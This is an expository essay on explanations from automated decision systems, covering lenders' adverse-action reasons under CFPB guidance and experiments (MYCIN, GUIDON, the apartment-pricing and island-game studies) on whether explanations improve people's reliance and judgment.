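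One permitted way of choosing the reasons compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose a lender awards points for three factors and requires a total of 100:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Income | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Past repayments | 40 | 35 | None |

The applicant has 90 points, and length of residence is the main reason for refusal because it has the largest shortfall. This method works because each factor has its own points. In the two-unit network, both inputs feed both intermediate units, so registration and income have no separate scores. A lender with such a network needs another method, and the CFPB accepts any that gives substantially similar results. However, different methods may give different reasons for the same refusal, and the applicant cannot tell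 what reason another method would have given.

A lender that gives "length of residence" as the reason for a decision explains it without showing the full derivation. The applicant can correct a wrong date, but can't tell whether another month or another five years of residence would have changed the result, or compare the rule applied with the lender's published policy.

HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders' use of A.I* describes two CFPB circulars that gave lenders guidance on using AI. The 2022 circular stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if the complexity of their algorithms makes those reasons difficult to identify. The 2023 circular warned lenders not to pick reasons from a sample form if those weren't the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

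The bureau withdrew 67 documents that day, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the notice does not cast doubt on the documents' conclusions. Although the explicit warning about AI was withdrawn, lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons under the regulation and its official interpretation, which make no exception for complex models.

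How applicants can use those reasons has changed more. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that a rule published in April 2026 removed from the regulation the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because of its effect on a protected group. Suppose a lender refuses many recent immigrants because of their length of residence. Each can still learn the reason, but to challenge the refusal under the revised regulation, they would have to show that the lender treated them differently because of a protected characteristic such as national origin, or deliberately used length of residence as a stand-in for it.

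## Whether people judge better when shown the reasoning

Accurate reasons help a refused applicant only if the applicant, or someone advising them, can use those reasons to tell a right decision from a wrong one. Researchers have run experiments on this since the days of expert systems, but their studies measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- *Understanding* is the ability to predict what a system will do, or to do its task without it.
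- *Reported trust* is how confident people say they are in the system.
- *Agreement* is how often they accept its outputs.
- *Appropriate reliance* means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

Only appropriate reliance amounts to better judgment, and the other three can rise without it. Suppose a caseworker in Ana's office reviews 100 recommendations to approve or refuse a claim, and 90 of them are right. With invented figures, her decisions might look like this:

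| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85 of 90 | 89 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Agreement | 90% | 98% |
| Correct final decisions | 90 | 90 |

The explanations make her accept four more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones, so she makes as many mistakes as before. A study that measured only agreement would still report a success.

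### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. It used backward chaining, and it asked the doctor for facts that its rules needed. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe two commands, WHY and HOW, that let the doctor inspect its reasoning during a consultation. In one of their examples, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital:

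1. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. Three conditions already hold, concerning the organism's reaction to a stain, its shape and its use of oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on a scale up to 1, that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria.
2. The doctor types WHY again. MYCIN prints the next rule up, which uses the family to identify the organism.
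3. The doctor asks HOW it established the organism's use of oxygen. MYCIN names the rule that led to this conclusion.
4. The doctor asks HOW it established the reaction to the stain. MYCIN replies that the doctor supplied this in answer to question 11.

MYCIN could answer because it kept a tree of its goals. For each goal, the tree recorded which rules the program had tried, whether each had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. The WHY command moved up this tree and the HOW command moved down it, so the doctor was reading parts of an execution log translated into English.

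Scott and colleagues argued that doctors would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions. But explanations could have that effect without ever helping a doctor notice bad advice.

### Reasons missing from the rules

William Clancey found a different problem while working on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, he objects that the rules leave out the reasons behind them. For example, one rule forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8 because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not record this reason, so a student could replay every step of a consultation without learning it.

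The omission matters most in an unusual case. If tetracycline were the only drug likely to save a child's life, a doctor could decide to accept stained teeth and make an exception, but only if they knew that the rule was meant to prevent staining.

Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were not medical reasons. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The developers assumed that children are not alcoholics, so they added the age condition to keep the program from asking about a child's drinking. A trace lists both conditions in the same way, so a student might conclude that being over 17 is itself a sign of the disease.

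The trace also omitted the strategy. A doctor may have good reasons to consider one diagnosis before another, but MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order the developers had entered them in. A user who typed WHY could see which goal a question served, but not why the program was pursuing that goal first.

Adding the missing reasons is hard. Clancey reports that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, since an account of how tetracycline damages teeth soon leads to the chemistry of bonding. He argues that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches an idea they already know, such as a harmful side effect. He wrote a program that did this for 40 rules about bacterial meningitis by relating each to a stage of infection. For the rule about alcoholics, it explained that alcoholism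 lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient less able to resist infection.

A false explanation can also help people learn. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has discredited this account, but Clancey says it is still a useful memory aid. Students who learned it would do well on a test of the rule, so success on such a test does not show that an explanation is true.

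Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, regarded justifications as accounts, given afterwards, of why somebody wrote a rule. They help people interpret and improve the rule but do not prove it right. In the 1970s he had thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct.

His original objection applies less strongly to Ana's claim than to medicine. A medical rule is only as good as the evidence behind it, whereas R3 is correct if it matches the regulation. An adviser can check this without knowing why the legislature chose 12 months. The legislature's purpose matters more where the meaning of a term such as "income" is open to dispute.

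### What persuaded auditors

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared the kinds of explanation that Clancey had distinguished. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing, which could supply three kinds of explanation. For Ana's claim, the equivalents would be:

- A *trace* states that she has held registration for 18 months and that R3 requires 12.
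- A *justification* adds why the rule exists, for example because the benefit is meant for people settled in the area.
- A *strategy* explanation describes the plan, such as checking residence before income because most claims fail there.

In Ye and Johnson's study, explanations made auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This supports Clancey's view that people want more than a list of the rules that fired. But the study looked at changes in belief, which are evidence of trust and agreement rather than better judgment. Auditors have to find wrong conclusions, and a convincing justification might make them just as willing to accept one.

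### A visible formula and an overpriced apartment

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to include cases in which the system is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, did this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model, a formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the price it produced. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others, but both versions gave the same rounded prices for the typical apartments, so any difference in people's estimates for those apartments came from how the model was presented.

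The first experiment ended with two unusual apartments, one of which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not account for this mismatch, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. A person who noticed the mismatch should have estimated a much lower price than the model did.

Showing the formula affected the four outcomes differently. Participants who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at predicting what the model would do, so they understood it better. They also reported more confidence in it than people with the hidden eight-feature version, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Yet they followed it no more closely on typical apartments, where copying the model's price would have made them more accurate. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of at least $50,000, so the study could have missed a smaller effect.

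Appropriate reliance got worse. People who saw a formula, whether it had two features or eight, corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who did not. The later experiments changed the conditions to find out why:

| Conditions | Participants | Did people who saw the formula correct the price less? |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Yes, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
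| Prices divided by ten | 750 | Yes, by about 0.3 |
| Own estimates made before seeing the model | 1,000 | No significant difference |
| Two-feature model, no warning | 397 | Yes, by about 0.4 |
| Two-feature model, with a warning about unusual apartments | 403 | No significant difference |

The effect sizes are small, and are rough conversions of the test statistics that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report. A difference of 0.4 standard deviations means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had not seen the formula would have corrected the price more about 60 per cent of the time. If the formula made no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent.

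The harm to error correction recurred in the second experiment, but the gain in reported confidence did not. Comparing the two presentations by asking people how they felt about the model would not have revealed this harm.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, since a sentence pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved people's estimates and removed the clear disadvantage of seeing the formula. They had also suspected *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen or written down. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the price the model would predict before giving their own estimate, and those who saw the formula guessed high. The fourth experiment dropped this step, but seeing the formula still made estimates worse when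 the sentence was absent, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation.

In the third experiment, people estimated the prices of all the apartments before they learned that a model existed. The researchers chose this order because of a problem in a pilot study, where participants estimated each apartment's price just before seeing the model's. Those with the two-feature formula had apparently learned to price apartments as the model did, because they started to give estimates close to the model's before they saw its answer. This is a concern for an office that relies on a caseworker for a second opinion, because a caseworker who has absorbed a system's method may repeat its mistakes.

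Based on these findings, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend that systems warn users about unusual cases, ask for their opinion first and show the formula only on request. The researchers had not tested all of this advice. They also note that the visible formula helped them find apartments the model would misprice, because they could see how much it added for each bathroom. This would have been much harder with a hidden formula.

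Details that distract someone deciding a single case may therefore help someone searching a system for faults. Genesereth and Ginsberg similarly thought a record of a program's steps was especially valuable to programmers looking for bugs. For Ana's office, this suggests giving auditors the full rules and logs, and caseworkers a short derivation with anything unusual marked.

A formula, however, gives a general method and leaves the reader to apply it, while Ana's derivation shows three steps about her. The experiments do not show whether three relevant lines would distract people as two or eight coefficients did. They also cannot show how people respond to a language model's chain of thought. The formula on the screen was the one that set the price, but a chain of thought can contain false steps or omit what determined the answer, so its reader has to judge the explanation as well as the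 case.

### Rules that teach and rules that confuse

Another group of experiments tested whether people did a task better by themselves after studying rules that a machine had learned. The computer scientist Donald Michie called a system's learning "ultra-strong" if they did. An earlier study had found this benefit for a simple classification task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) looked for harm as well as benefit.

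Participants learned to play a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory contains one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each territory corresponds to a square on the ordinary board, but few players would notice, so they could not rely on their experience of the ordinary game.

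A program learned winning strategies as logical rules, using the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none. The opponent can block only one pair, so you complete the other. Without the idea of a pair, the rule would be to find a move after which no reply can prevent your win. Both rules are correct, but a player can apply the first by counting pairs instead of imagining every reply.

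Ai and colleagues proposed that a rule helps people only if it falls within a "cognitive window" with two limits. If the rule comes from too large a space of possible rules, studying it will leave people worse off than practice alone. A rule will also bring no benefit if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem from basic principles. They estimated this work by adding up the symbols in every statement that a program evaluates when it applies the rule. Looking up a single legal move counts as 34 units on their scale, and the rule with pairs takes less work in total than the one without them.

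The experiments compared people who saw only which practice moves were right with people who also saw explanations in words and pictures. Everyone answered 15 questions before the practice and 15 afterwards. Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues attribute this partly to adults already knowing the game and to schoolchildren being overwhelmed.

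In an online sample playing the island game, people who had seen the explanations did better on two-move wins (p = 0.028, with 29 people in each group). The explanations made no difference to one-move wins, where a player only has to spot a line that can be completed. Ai and colleagues also report that people shown rules outside the window did significantly worse at the game than those who had learned alone. The rules quickly become more complex. To follow the program's rule for winning in three moves, the player must make a move that creates exactly one pair, consider a reply that leaves the player with none, and then apply the two-move rule to the resulting position.

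The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the p-value suggests. Ai and colleagues tested three kinds of question, and a common correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. They also analysed only the 58 of 90 participants whose initial scores were close to average. This reasonably excluded people who already played well, but the result may not apply to beginners who struggle or to experts.

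Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that for some pairs of tasks, people understood more if they learned the simpler one first, and that explanations during the first task could improve their understanding of the second. This agrees with Clancey's observation that an explanation has to connect with something the learner already knows. Some participants also rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones, as quicksort does.

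All these rules were correct, and the players had to learn from them. A claimant instead has to find out whether a decision is wrong. Someone might learn R1 to R4 perfectly from an office's explanations and still not notice that the office's limit for a household of three is out of date.

### Why studies of experts are rare

*Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, examined 273 studies that used rules, programs or other symbols to explain or constrain deep neural networks. It found few studies with human subjects. The review still claims that symbolic explanations align more closely with human reasoning than other kinds do, a claim that would have to be tested with people. For high-stakes systems, it recommends including user studies or tests designed around the needs of auditors.

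The shortage is partly due to the sample sizes such studies need. Suppose caseworkers catch 50 per cent of wrong recommendations when they see no derivation and 60 per cent when they see one. A study needs about 390 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and each caseworker reviews 20, each sees one wrong recommendation on average. The study would then need nearly 800 caseworkers across both groups, compared with the 20 auditors whom Ye and Johnson recruited.

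Researchers can plant more errors in the files, but that changes what they measure. Caseworkers who find a mistake in every third file will start to look for mistakes, while those who have seen fifty correct recommendations in a row may stop checking. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues always put the unusual apartments last because earlier research found that people trust a model less after seeing it fail. Their results therefore describe people's first encounter with a large error, and behaviour might change after several.

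Time and motivation also matter. Participants in the apartment studies received a fixed $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, and Ai and colleagues kept their sessions to about an hour. A refused claimant may have weeks to appeal and a strong reason to read every line, and an adviser who handles many refusals may recognise an outdated limit at once. Both could gain more from a derivation than participants in these experiments gained from a formula. A caseworker who has to clear a hundred files by the end of the day might gain less.

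A study closer to Ana's situation would give benefit advisers real refusals, some with a false fact, some with an outdated rule and some with a disputed reading of "income". One group would receive derivations, and another only the decisions and files. The researchers would count how many wrong refusals and how many correct ones each group challenged. They should report the three kinds of error separately, because a derivation could make a mistyped figure easier to find without helping advisers question what the office had counted as income.
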